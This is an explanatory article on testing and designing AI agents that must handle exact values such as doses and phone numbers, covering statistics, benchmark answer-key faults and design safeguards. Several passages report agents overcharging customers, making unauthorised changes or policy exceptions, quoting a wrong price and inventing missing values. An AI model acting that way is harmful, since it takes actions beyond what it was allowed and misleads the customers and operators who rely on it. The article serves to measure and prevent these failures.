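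Newer models still vary. Researchers at Princeton University, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off the random choice of tokens, yet outcomes still differed between runs. They measure consistency for each task as

C = (2p − 1)²

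where p is the share of runs that succeed. C is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that dials the same wrong number every time is perfectly consistent, so this score means little without the accuracy beside it.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent has a true error rate of p. The probability that it gets through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean trials needed to rule out an error rate of p or more with 95% confidence:

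(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Turned around, this is the *rule of three*: no errors in n trials still allows a true error rate of about 3/n.

| Trials without an error | The true error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

GPT-6's perfect score on about 40 returns is compatible with an error rate of one return in 14. To claim that an agent makes no more than one error in a thousand, a tester needs 2,995 trials without an error. If the agent makes one error, the tester needs about 4,750 trials in total.

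The tester should fix the number of trials and allowed errors beforehand. Adding trials after each failure until the result looks good gives a bad agent extra chances to pass. A strict test can also fail a good agent. An agent that errs on average once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995.

Some requirements are too strict to test in practice. In the earlier example, reading a phone number from the patient's record was worth a cent unless fewer than one in 27,000 emailed numbers were wrong. Showing that emailed numbers were that reliable would require checking about 81,000 of them and finding no errors.

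All these figures assume independent trials drawn from the kind of work the agent will do. Running 30 phone numbers 100 times each gives 3,000 trials, but those trials are little guide to how the agent will do on a harder 31st number. *Task Success Is Not Enough* has 201 tasks built from 47 templates, and it treats the template as the unit when it estimates uncertainty. A tester can do the same by drawing 47 templates at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score. After repeating this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the scores gives a range for the true score. This method fails when the agent has made no errors, because every recalculated score is then perfect. The rule of three still works in that case, with the number of templates as a cautious value for n.

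### Counting errors by harm

Rabanser and colleagues checked the τ-bench conversations for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, incorrect charges or refunds, skipped identity checks, and giving in to customers who wanted an exception to policy. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind across all the models. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and most violations were minor.

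An earlier review of τ-bench logs, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), found that Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to a customer with a budget of $1,000, and used the wrong payment method. GPT-5 also completed a purchase with the wrong payment method. A check of the amount alone wouldn't catch a wrong payment method, because the error is in an identifier.

Rabanser and colleagues weight each violation by severity: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If a task has several, only the worst counts. The safety score is then

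S = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

If 16 of 100 tasks have a minor violation, the score is 1 − 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.96. Four tasks with a serious violation give the same score. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare, severe failures, but the safety score can hide them too. It also counts a serious violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, while the invented phone example counted reaching a stranger as 100 times as bad as reaching a dead line. A builder who can roughly estimate the harm from each kind of error should use those estimates and list the worst errors individually.

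GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models in the study, judged the violations. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge can be unreliable. The finding about charges and refunds is plausible, but the exact rates are less reliable.

### Testing the judgement itself

An agent can pass all these tests by being exact about everything. To find out whether it can tell when exactness matters, a tester can request the same value for two uses, only one of which requires an exact answer.

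Suppose the delivery company is exporting a container of medical equipment. An email from the warehouse says that the load weighs "about 400 kg", and a member of staff can weigh it in five minutes. In one conversation, the agent has to decide whether a van that carries 1,000 kg can take the load to the port. In another, it has to enter the container's total weight on the export declaration, which must be the actual weight. The email is enough for the van but not for the declaration. Each pair has four possible results:

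| | Declaration: gets the load weighed | Declaration: enters 400 kg |
|---|---|---|
| **Van: uses the email** | Right both times | Too loose |
| **Van: gets the load weighed** | Too strict | Wrong both times |

The pair should count as a success only if both decisions are right. An agent that always orders a weighing or always trusts the email gets half the individual decisions right but none of the pairs.

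The two kinds of mistake also need separate counts, because they rarely cost the same. Suppose a loose mistake (a wrong declaration) costs $200 and a strict one (a needless weighing) costs $3. Over 200 pairs, one agent makes 8 loose mistakes and 60 strict ones, which cost $1,780 in total. Another makes 30 loose mistakes and 5 strict ones, which cost $6,015, even though it makes about half as many mistakes overall.

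The requests shouldn't contain words such as "exact" or "roughly", because the agent could then follow the wording without judging what the number is for. A second round could add those words to test whether a clearer request fixes the problem. Some pairs should offer no way to get the exact value. In those pairs, the agent should still use the estimate for the van, but it should ask instead of filing the declaration.

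TaxCalcBench doesn't test whether a model can judge how exact a value has to be, because the model answers once and the scorer applies two rules to the same answer. The 540 pairs that Li and colleagues gave to GPT-6 Astra come closer, but they test the choice between acting, asking and relaxing a constraint.

### When the answer key is wrong

Like MedCalc-Bench, τ-bench has some wrong reference answers. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy rose significantly on the remaining tasks, and the agents' confidence matched their results better, since an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the reference answer is wrong.

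In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found faults in all nine benchmarks they audited. One tax benchmark's scorer deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected it. The scorer also rejected every answer when the correct tax was zero. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults and rescored the same answers, the number accepted rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91 for the three models they tested. In another benchmark, the reference program ignored an instruction to enter zero in place of a negative number, which in one case turned a $703 tax bill into a $387 refund. Correcting the program changed 27 of 300 reference answers.

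Other faults let wrong answers pass. One scheduling task required gaps of no more than an hour, but its checker allowed gaps of up to 24 hours. In a budgeting task, an agent had to tell managers what their equipment would cost and whether they could afford it. The checker gave full credit to replies that had the right totals but were wrong about whether the managers could afford the equipment.

People usually look for faulty answer keys among failed runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes an automated check that uses a model to classify each failure as the agent's fault or the key's, based on the transcript, the policy and the answer key. The check skips runs that passed, so it would not have found the 24-hour gap. Testers should read a sample of both passed and failed runs.

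Comparing two independent calculations is another way to find errors. Han and colleagues compared 50 cells of a tax program written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference program and proved that 43 were equivalent. Six of the seven differences were errors in the new program. The seventh was an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

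Models can also audit a whole benchmark cheaply. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks*, had models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software setup. They found 12 defects in a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks that experts had already reviewed several times, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. Checking 50 tasks in another benchmark with five models cost less than $15. Experts still have to decide which of the reported problems are real.

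If a reference is only approximate, the scorer may need some tolerance even for an exact value. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) compares tax rules with an established tax calculator that reduces one exemption smoothly, although the law reduces it in steps. The results differ by $2 to $52, so the study allows a 1% error and also reports exact agreement. But on a $5,000 tax bill, that tolerance would also hide a $50 mistake by an agent.

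### Graders that pass near misses

Testers often use a language model to grade answers written in prose, and it may be too forgiving of near misses. Soni's judging models were told to accept "reasonable rounding", and Claude Opus 5.5 passed some of the faulty radiation calculations in Nusrat's test. Neither study measured how often graders pass near misses in general.

For a phone number or tariff code, the grading model can copy the value out of the agent's reply, and a program, rather than the model, can compare it with the reference. The model shouldn't see the reference while it copies, or it may write the correct value in place of the agent's wrong one.

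Any grader needs to be tested too. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested grading programs on deliberately damaged work, such as a customer-service run without its last change to the database or a software fix with one line missing. They also removed individual checks from a grader to see whether any of their examples exposed the loss, because if none does, the examples aren't testing that check.

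For the delivery company, the damaged answers could include a phone number with two digits swapped, the right number for the wrong patient, and a dose of 169 mg. The tester should also include correct answers in unusual formats, because Zhang and colleagues found that graders written by AI coding agents erred mainly by rejecting correct work. Even if the grader catches all of 300 damaged answers, it could still miss up to about one in a hundred, by the rule of three.

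## Designs that keep the model from writing the exact value

If tests show that an agent sometimes miscopies phone numbers, its builder can change the phone tool so that the agent never has to write one. As in the earlier example of the patient with the 2:40 appointment, the model picks the appointment and ordinary software dials the number on record. This prevents copying errors, though the model could still choose the wrong appointment.

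In other designs, too, the model interprets the request and makes the choices, while software supplies or calculates the exact value.

### The "same request 100 times" test

Omni Calculator, the company behind the ORCA benchmark, decides which values need this treatment using a test that its contributor describes in Entrepreneur. If 100 runs of the same request must return the same answer, the answer should come from a *deterministic tool*, a program that always returns the same output for the same input. A patient's phone number and dose meet that condition, but an estimated arrival time doesn't, because "about 2:40" and "between half past two and three" are equally useful.

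The test is about what the task requires, so running the model 100 times can't answer it. Even if all 100 answers agreed, by the rule of three a different answer could still occur in up to about 3% of runs.

Some values should be the same every time, even though no simple program can produce them. For example, the same T-shirt should always get the same tariff code, but somebody first has to work out the code from a seller's messy listing. Software can then store the code and return it for later shipments until the tariff schedule changes. A deterministic tool can also be wrong every time, like the program that treated hydrocortisone as cortisone.

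### Calculating with software

A calculator removes arithmetic errors, but the model can still enter the wrong numbers or miscopy the result. For doses, software can prevent both. The delivery company's dosing tool could take only the patient and the drug as inputs. It would read the body surface area from the record, do the multiplication and enter the dose from the banding table. The model could not enter a dose itself because the tool call would have no field for one.

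Entrepreneur gives the example of a mortgage lender's website where the model passes a visitor's figures and the standard formula to a calculation service such as Wolfram Alpha, then writes its reply around the result. Suppose the visitor wants to buy a $350,000 house with a $50,000 down payment and borrow the rest for 30 years at 6%. The monthly payment is $1,798.65. If the model enters the house price as the loan amount, the service correctly calculates the payment on a $350,000 loan, which is $2,098.43. If the visitor has typed the figures into a form, the website can avoid this error by putting them into the formula directly, without going through the model.

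When a model uses a calculator, the main remaining error is a correct calculation on the wrong input. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a task in which Llama 4 Maverick had to add up the orders from certain regions. It succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts. In one failed attempt, it included orders from other regions in the total it reported.

At the accounting company Campfire, the model writes a program that applies a set of rules to the transactions. The Observer article acknowledges that the program, the data or the rules can be wrong. But people can test a saved program and run it again. This advantage largely disappears if the model writes a new program for every request, because two programs may put the same Uber ride in different categories.

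### Short labels for long identifiers

Software can replace an identifier with a short label before the model sees it, then swap the real value back in. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent copying customers' details from a spreadsheet into a sales database. If the agent looks at the rows, it sees labels such as PHONE_1 and EMAIL_1. When its code sends a row to the database, software looks up each label and restores the real value. Hiding the real values from the model also protects the customers' privacy.

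Labels also help with identifiers that aren't private. Many databases identify records by UUIDs, long strings of letters and digits that are usually random. According to Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, Claude was significantly more precise at retrieving records when readable names or simple numbers replaced the UUIDs, though the article gives no figures.

A wrong label can be harder to detect than a wrong UUID. A made-up UUID almost certainly matches no record, so the lookup fails. But if 20 patient records are labeled ITEM-1 to ITEM-20, the style Verma recommends in *LLMs as Unreliable Narrators*, a made-up ITEM-7 retrieves a real record that has nothing to do with the request. One remedy is to have the agent write the patient's name beside the label, so that software can reject a pair that doesn't match.

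Software should also replace a label with the original value only if the model has written the label exactly. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a system that uses labels to hide private details from a cloud model. It restores the original value only if the label is in its table and passes further consistency checks, and it leaves altered or invented labels unresolved. Although an edit tool can tolerate a misquoted passage, software that changed an unknown phone label to the nearest known one might call a stranger.

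### Choosing from a closed list

When all the possible answers are known, software can give the model a list of them and reject anything else. A scheduling tool might list the day's eight patients and "none of these". The model can't invent a patient, although it can still pick the wrong one. Without "none of these", it would have to pick a patient even if the request concerned someone who wasn't on the list.

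The model also needs a way to tell the options apart. Verma's code adds "(2)" to the second of two identical titles. That wouldn't help with two patients called Maria Jones, but adding their dates of birth would. Lists can also get too long. Verma notes that OpenAI's system accepts at most 1,000 listed values in total. The US tariff schedule has far more codes than that, so an agent would have to choose the code one level at a time.

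*System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) applies this idea to the whole tool call. Its agents generate no text. Software lists the possible values for each input, and a *decision model* gives every option a probability in a single step. For the request "send a nurse to flat 12 at 2:40 for 90 minutes", the options for the length of the visit might include 12, 90 and "not specified". If a required value is missing, the agent asks the user for it with a fixed prompt.

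Tzanis and Klontzas compared six of these agents with nine language models, each run with and without reasoning, on requests for 157 medical imaging and biomedical tools. Across 10,888 tool calls, all 33,945 of the System 1 agents' values appeared in the request, the tool's description or the listed options. Depending on the model and setting, 5.5% to 19.7% of the language-model agents' calls contained at least one value found in none of these places. Most of these values were file paths, technical options and other details that the user hadn't mentioned, and some may have been harmless.

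The zero is nearly automatic, because the agents could only choose values that the test counted as grounded. An agent that sent a nurse for 12 minutes would have passed. Accuracy on whole requests is more informative. The best System 1 agent got 93.9% of them fully correct, only slightly more than the 91.3% for the best language-model agent. All the language models ran on a single workstation, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

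The study also included 174 requests that left out a required value. The scoring required a tool call with the missing value left blank, so an agent that only asked the user for the value counted as wrong, although asking is often the best response. The System 1 agents handled 86.2% to 93.7% of these requests correctly under this rule, compared with at most 5.7% for the language-model agents, which makes the comparison unfair to the language models. The worst language-model agent invented the missing value in 62.1% of the requests, which is more worrying than the low scores. Each System 1 agent filled it in only two to six times, using another value from the request.

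The language-model agents were better at filling in values for several kinds of database. Each figure in the table is the average share of stated values that agents of that type filled in correctly.

| Tools | System 1 agents | Language models with reasoning | Language models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 82.9% | 95.4% | 88.2% |
| Metabolomics | 88.6% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
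| Chemistry | 89.6% | 93.6% | 91.6% |
| Genomics | 84.5% | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| 3D image classification | 98.2% | 80.4% | 91.2% |
| Image segmentation with nnU-Net | 93.8% | 80.5% | 83.0% |

The way the software builds its lists may explain part of this. For names and search terms, it offers phrases of up to three words from the request. The agent may therefore be unable to choose a disease with a five-word name unless the user puts the name in quotation marks.

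### Sending records straight to the screen

Many agents search a database and then rewrite the results for the user. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (ICML 2026 workshop), Hoang measured the errors this causes in an AI travel agent in commercial use. Hoang gave the agent real flight listings saved in advance and asked it only to present them. The study ran 50 queries with each of four ways of delivering the results, for 200 trials.

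Three of the four methods had the model rewrite the flight data as a formatted table, as JSON (a text format that programs can read) or as output that had to follow a schema, which defines the fields and the type of value each can hold. With all three, the agent corrupted 11% to 13% of the cells, and no error message appeared. It gave wrong times, shortened names and left out rows. A schema can require a departure time for every flight, but it can't ensure that the time is right.

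Only the version with a schema got through the longest lists, and it took 1.5 times as long. With the other formats, the model silently dropped flights or the connection broke off at a streaming limit.

In the fourth method, Hoang's remedy, software sent the flight records straight to the user's screen while the model wrote the accompanying text. Every cell was correct because the model never rewrote any, and the results arrived 3.8 times faster than with the formatted table. But the test gave the agent the right flights, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have found them.

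The corruption rate may also exaggerate how many individual cells were wrong. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) describes a scoring policy, carried over from the first study, that gives zero to any table with the wrong number of rows. A table that lost one flight would count as entirely wrong.

Enforcing a format can make the values less accurate. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt asked for the format, all the entries were valid and 91.5% were right. When software forced the model to follow the format as it wrote, only 48% were right, though all were still valid and would have passed a check of the format alone. One 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one. The duration was the only mistake in 102 of the 104 wrong entries, so this may be a quirk of one small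 model on one task.

Hoang's follow-up tested whole conversations, in which customers narrowed their results with requests such as "only afternoon departures". In one version of the agent, the model rewrote the table each time. In the version the company uses, the flights stay in storage. The model turns each request into a filter, and software applies it and sends the matching rows to the screen. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 45.7% of the replies were fully correct when the model rewrote the table and 92.3% when it didn't. Hoang works for the company, but the gap is large and also appeared with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

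Longer tables were much harder to rewrite. Flash was right 83% of the time with five rows of search results and 6% of the time with 100, while the company's version made no errors at any size in that test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still right half the time with 198 rows. Both models date from 2025, so current ones can probably handle longer tables.

In nearly all the failed rewrites that Hoang examined, every flight was real but the table had the wrong set of flights. In one conversation, the model showed 55 of 74 flights and then answered the next question from that shortened list.

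The company's version gave 26 wrong replies, and in 22 of them the model had chosen the wrong filter. The customer then sees accurate details of real flights, but not the flights they asked for. Showing the filter above the table, for example "departing after 12:00", would make the mistake easier to notice.

When a customer has to agree to a price, the software needs to calculate the charge first and display it itself, so that the customer sees the amount they will actually pay. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a simulated airline conversation in which an agent running on Mistral-Large-3 said that an upgrade would cost $69. The customer agreed, and the system charged $209.

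### Marking numbers that match their source

Sometimes a number has to appear in a sentence that the model writes. For this case, Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a way to show readers which numbers match a record. It works as follows:

1. Software retrieves the data and gives each value an ID.
2. The model writes each number inside a tag that contains the ID.
3. The display software compares the number with the stored value, using a rule declared in advance.
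4. The software marks a match as verified and puts a warning on a mismatch. A number without a tag appears with no mark.

The model can't award the mark itself, because the display software ignores any tick or "verified" in the model's text.

Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, uses the Philippines' 2024 economic growth as an example. The stored figure is about 5.692%. The 0.25-point tolerance in the last row is invented.

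| Declared rule | The model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 5.69% | Warning |
| Round to one decimal place | 5.7% | Verified |
| Round to a whole number | 6% | Verified |
| Within 0.25 points, with a word such as "about" | about 5.5% | Verified |

Another rule accepts agreed abbreviations, such as 12K for 12,000.

The choice of rule determines which approximate values pass. Solatorio gives 6% as an example of a harmful error when the official figure is 5.7%, yet 6% counts as verified under the whole-number rule. By Solatorio's definition of that rule, the software rounds both numbers before comparing them, so even 6.4% would pass. Rounding only the stored value and requiring the model's number to equal the result would be safer.

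A verified number can still be the wrong one. If the model writes the 2023 figure with its correct ID but says it is for 2024, the number matches its record and is marked as verified. The method also doesn't check whether the source is right, and it doesn't yet cover numbers calculated from several records, such as ratios. Solatorio proves that the software can't mark a mismatched number as verified, but gives no figures for how often models add the tags.

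A builder could also have the model write only the ID and let software insert the number. That would rule out copying errors, though the model could still choose the wrong ID.

### When strict separation costs more than it gains

These designs work best when a request states the value or clearly identifies a record, but people are often vaguer. If a patient asks for "the last visit before I collect the kids", software that lists the times mentioned in the request won't find any. The studies provide little evidence about such requests. Hoang excluded the phrase "red-eye" from the test conversations and used wording such as "departing after 9pm" instead. Tzanis and Klontzas wrote mostly explicit instructions and didn't score values that required outside knowledge. The delivery company's agent could interpret the patient's phrase, asking about school hours if necessary, and then choose from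 the free times in the calendar.

Each design also adds software to maintain. Somebody has to add new patients to the lists and keep the tariff codes current. Anthropic points out that running code written by a model requires a secure environment, limits on computing resources and monitoring.

Restrictions that help one model can hold back a later one. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* describes how the company gave its coding agent a to-do list and reminded it of its goal every five turns. Later models took the reminders to mean they had to stick to the list even when they needed to change course, so Anthropic replaced the tool. That is a reason to review planning aids regularly, but it matters less for restrictions on writing exact values, since even a much better model gains little from retyping a phone number. Newer models also aren't always better at a particular job. According to Observer,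 Campfire once went back to an earlier model because the new one did worse on its customers' work.

Models can also decide when to use a program. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude runs code for calculations that need precision or involve large numbers or many steps, but answers simple arithmetic and simple unit conversions directly. This is sensible for most work, because sending every sum to a separate tool would add delay for little benefit.

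Letting the model decide when to run code leaves too much to its judgement for doses. Claude may skip code when a calculation looks simple, such as multiplying 1.4 by 135 or converting units, and its tenfold error with the two-year-old's meropenem was in a unit conversion. A builder can instruct Claude to run code for every dose, but it might not always comply. If the dosing tool has no field for the dose, the model can't enter its own figure even when it ignores the instruction.

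## Checks before the agent acts

When the only source for an exact value is a caller's voice or a scanned letter, the model has to write the value itself. Software and people can still check it before the agent uses it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that no single control catches every failure, so agents need several layers of checks, especially when the stakes are high or nobody can undo the action.

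The checks that take the least effort should run first, so that reviewers don't spend time on errors that software can stop early. This table lists the checks in order of effort, starting with the least.

| Check | What it catches | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A missing digit, or a letter where a digit belongs | Any wrong value of the right length |
| Check digit | Most copying slips | Someone else's valid number, and some invented ones |
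| Plausible range | Very large errors, such as most tenfold overdoses | A wrong dose that would suit another patient |
| Comparison with an authoritative record | Any difference from the record | A mistake in the record, or the right value from the wrong record |
| Independent second entry | A slip in only one of the entries | The same mistake in both |
| Read-back | A misheard value, if the caller notices | An error that the agent fails to correct, as voice agents often did |
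| Question to the user | A missing fact or an unclear request | A confident wrong answer, like the one about the cough drop |
| Human approval | A choice that makes no sense to someone who knows the case | Small slips that a hurried reviewer overlooks |

### Check digits

Whoever issues an identifier can calculate its last digit from the others, so that software can spot many copying errors without looking anything up. Credit cards and many government identifiers use a method called the Luhn algorithm. Suppose the delivery company wants to add a check digit to the patient reference 5318:

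1. Starting with the rightmost digit, double every second one. The 8 becomes 16 and the 3 becomes 6, while the 1 and the 5 stay as they are.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9, so 16 becomes 7.
3. Add everything up: 5 + 6 + 1 + 7 = 19.
4. Add the digit that brings the total to a multiple of 10. Here that is 1, so the full reference is 53181.

If the agent writes 53681 instead, the total is 5 + 6 + 6 + 7 + 1 = 25, and the software rejects it. After doubling and subtracting, the ten digits still have ten different values, so one wrong digit always changes the total by 1 to 9. The method also catches swaps of neighbouring digits, except swaps between 09 and 90.

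That suits the errors people make most often. When the Dutch mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff classified 12,112 errors in six-digit numbers, about 79% were a single wrong digit and another 10% were two neighbouring digits swapped.

A language model can also invent a number, and the check is much weaker against that. For any first four digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes. An invented reference therefore passes one time in ten, unless the model has worked out the right check digit. If the agent invents three numbers, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. An agent that keeps the first four digits and tries every last digit will always find one that passes. After a failed check, the agent should go back to the source instead of adjusting the number.

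International bank account numbers (IBANs) have two check digits. To check an IBAN, software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. The same method gives the reference 5318 the check digits 52, because 531852 leaves a remainder of 1. If the 1 in the reference is changed to a 6, the check fails because 536852 leaves a remainder of 54.

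The bank check catches any error in a single digit and any swap of neighbouring digits, including 09 and 90. Only about one in 97 invented numbers passes. But neither method checks whether a valid number belongs to the right person, so if an agent copies another patient's account number, that number passes both.

Phone numbers don't have even this protection. Under the international standard from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, they consist of parts such as a country code and a national number, with no check digit. Adding one now would be hard. If the last of the ten digits in American numbers became a check digit, about nine in ten existing numbers would fail the check, because carriers assigned them without one.

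### Soft and hard limits on doses

Quantities have no check digits either, but software can compare them with a plausible range. Many hospital infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, do this before they start. A dose outside the *soft limit* triggers a warning that the nurse can override, while a dose outside the *hard limit* requires the nurse to change it or stop using the pump's dosing software.

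Staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts from smart infusion pumps in a study of 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions from 2014 to 2020 (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*). The pumps produced about 33 alerts per 100 infusions. Staff changed the settings after an alert in about 3% of infusions, and 68% of those changes followed hard-limit alerts.

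The authors all worked for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. Their data don't show how many of the overridden doses were mistakes, and nurses often have good reason to exceed a usual dose. The study also defined every hard stop as a "good catch", so the data don't show that each one prevented harm.

Hard limits can stop extreme errors. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum over three years, some by as much as 29 times. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts and found that 15 were real discrepancies. The other five may have been nurses filling the tube quickly before an infusion.

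Systems for ordering drugs have the same problem with warnings. Staff can override more than 90% of them, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, and frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied a Shanghai hospital whose software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024. How often a flag stopped the prescription depended on what the doctor had to do next:

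| Type of alert | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.91% |

The alerts covered different prescriptions, so requiring a response may not explain the whole difference. Still, a builder shouldn't expect much from a message that the user or the agent can ignore.

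A limit also catches only the errors its rule covers. At first, the Shanghai system flagged two to four prescriptions a month for the wrong dose of one nasal spray. After pharmacists revised the rule for children aged 3 to 11, it flagged 3,022 in May.

### Why a plausible near miss passes

A dose range has to include the right dose for every patient it covers, so it also includes many doses that are wrong for a particular patient. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this for a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki. The researchers set soft limits 10% above the highest usual dose of each drug, then programmed pumps with deliberate errors for two imaginary babies.

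All 32 tenfold errors produced an alert, but only 38 of the 64 twofold and fivefold errors did. When the researchers entered the rate for one drug on a pump set up for another, the pump gave an alert in 24 of 98 tests.

The reason is clear from the limit for fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The limit was 2.2 micrograms per kilogram per hour. If a baby should get 0.5, a doubled dose is 1.0, which is normal for another baby. The smallest overdose that the pump can catch is

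limit ÷ correct dose

For this baby it is 4.4 times the correct dose, while for a baby who needs 2.0 it is only 1.1 times.

The delivery company's doses have the same problem. At 135 mg per square metre, doses for adults with body surface areas from 1.2 to 2.4 square metres range from 162 to 324 mg. A check against that range would catch 819 mg, but it would pass 169 mg for the patient whose calculated dose is 189 mg, even though 169 mg is outside the 6% tolerance.

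Narrowing the range for everyone would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms. A better check is to recalculate the dose from the patient's own record and compare the two results. This catches the 169 mg dose but not an error in the recorded body surface area, because both calculations use that figure.

### Second opinions that share a mistake

For *independent second entry*, two people or systems read the same source separately, and software compares what they wrote. An error gets through only if the second entry is also wrong and contains the same wrong value. The share of errors that gets through is therefore

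P(second entry is wrong, given that the first is wrong) × P(both give the same wrong value, given that both are wrong)

Comparing two separate answers to the same question misses an error when both give the same wrong value. Suppose a second careful person fails on 1% of the cases that the first got wrong, and gives the same wrong value in 10% of those. Only one error in 1,000 would get through. If a second run of the same model fails on 60% of the cases that the first run got wrong, and repeats the wrong value half the time, 30% of errors get through. These figures are invented, but models do repeat their mistakes.

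Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers from the same model coincide. Althoubi ran models eight times on each problem and calculated

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where n is the number of wrong answers to a problem and nₐ is how many of them gave the particular answer a. If six runs are wrong and four of those agree, while the other two each give something different, C is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5), or 0.4.

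Two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 were tested on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If wrong answers were spread evenly, two would match about one time in 1,000. With reasoning turned on, they matched 19% to 26% of the time, and about half the time on MATH-500, a broader set of mathematics problems. Reasoning made the models wrong less often, but in all ten comparisons their wrong answers matched more often with reasoning than without it.

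Models can also repeat their errors when they read values from images. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow paths in a picture and give a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of one model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 41.7% to 74.3% of the time, depending on the model (46.5% for GPT-5.4 and 59.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5). An agent that misreads a smudged digit on a scanned order may misread it the same way again.

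Even when most runs agree, their answer can be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests in which models answered each hard science question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. That model dates from 2025, and errors should be much rarer in simple copying, but the result is a good reason not to use agreement as a measure of confidence.

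Checking an answer with a different model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they come from the same developer or have similar designs, and that more accurate models also share more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't show which one.

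A model asked to check a finished entry sees the first answer, unlike a model asked to make a second entry. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, planted 39 errors, such as wrong dates and swapped columns, in data taken from documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, found two of them. Newer models should do much better, though they still missed some errors in Nusrat's radiation test.

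A second entry adds little unless its likely mistakes differ from those of the first. The company could have a person type the dose from the scan without seeing the agent's reading, or compare that reading with the electronic order if the hospital sent one.

### When to ask, and whom

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, give a formula for choosing between asking the user, looking something up, taking a step that the agent can undo and taking one that it can't. For each option, they calculate

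value = P(success) − λ × cost − η × P(critical error)

A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation. The weights λ and η set how much the cost and critical errors count, respectively.

Suppose λ is 1 and the agent has to cancel a drug order for Maria Jones, but two patients have that name.

| Option | P(success) | Cost | P(critical error) | Value if η = 0.5 | Value if η = 5 |
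|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel now | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Search recent messages first | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.915 | 0.69 |
| Ask the caller | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.885 | 0.84 |

The agent should search if a wrong cancellation is easy to fix, but ask if it could make a patient miss a treatment. The probabilities are hard to estimate. The researchers trained a small model to estimate them and used it to guide other small models, whose scores on a test of tool use rose only slightly.

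Human approval is usually the last check, but there is little direct evidence on how well reviewers spot one wrong digit in fluent text. The closest evidence comes from hospitals. Kuitunen and colleagues examined 21 reports of wrong infusion rates in the Helsinki unit. Failure to double-check the rate contributed to nine of the errors, and a heavy workload contributed to eight.

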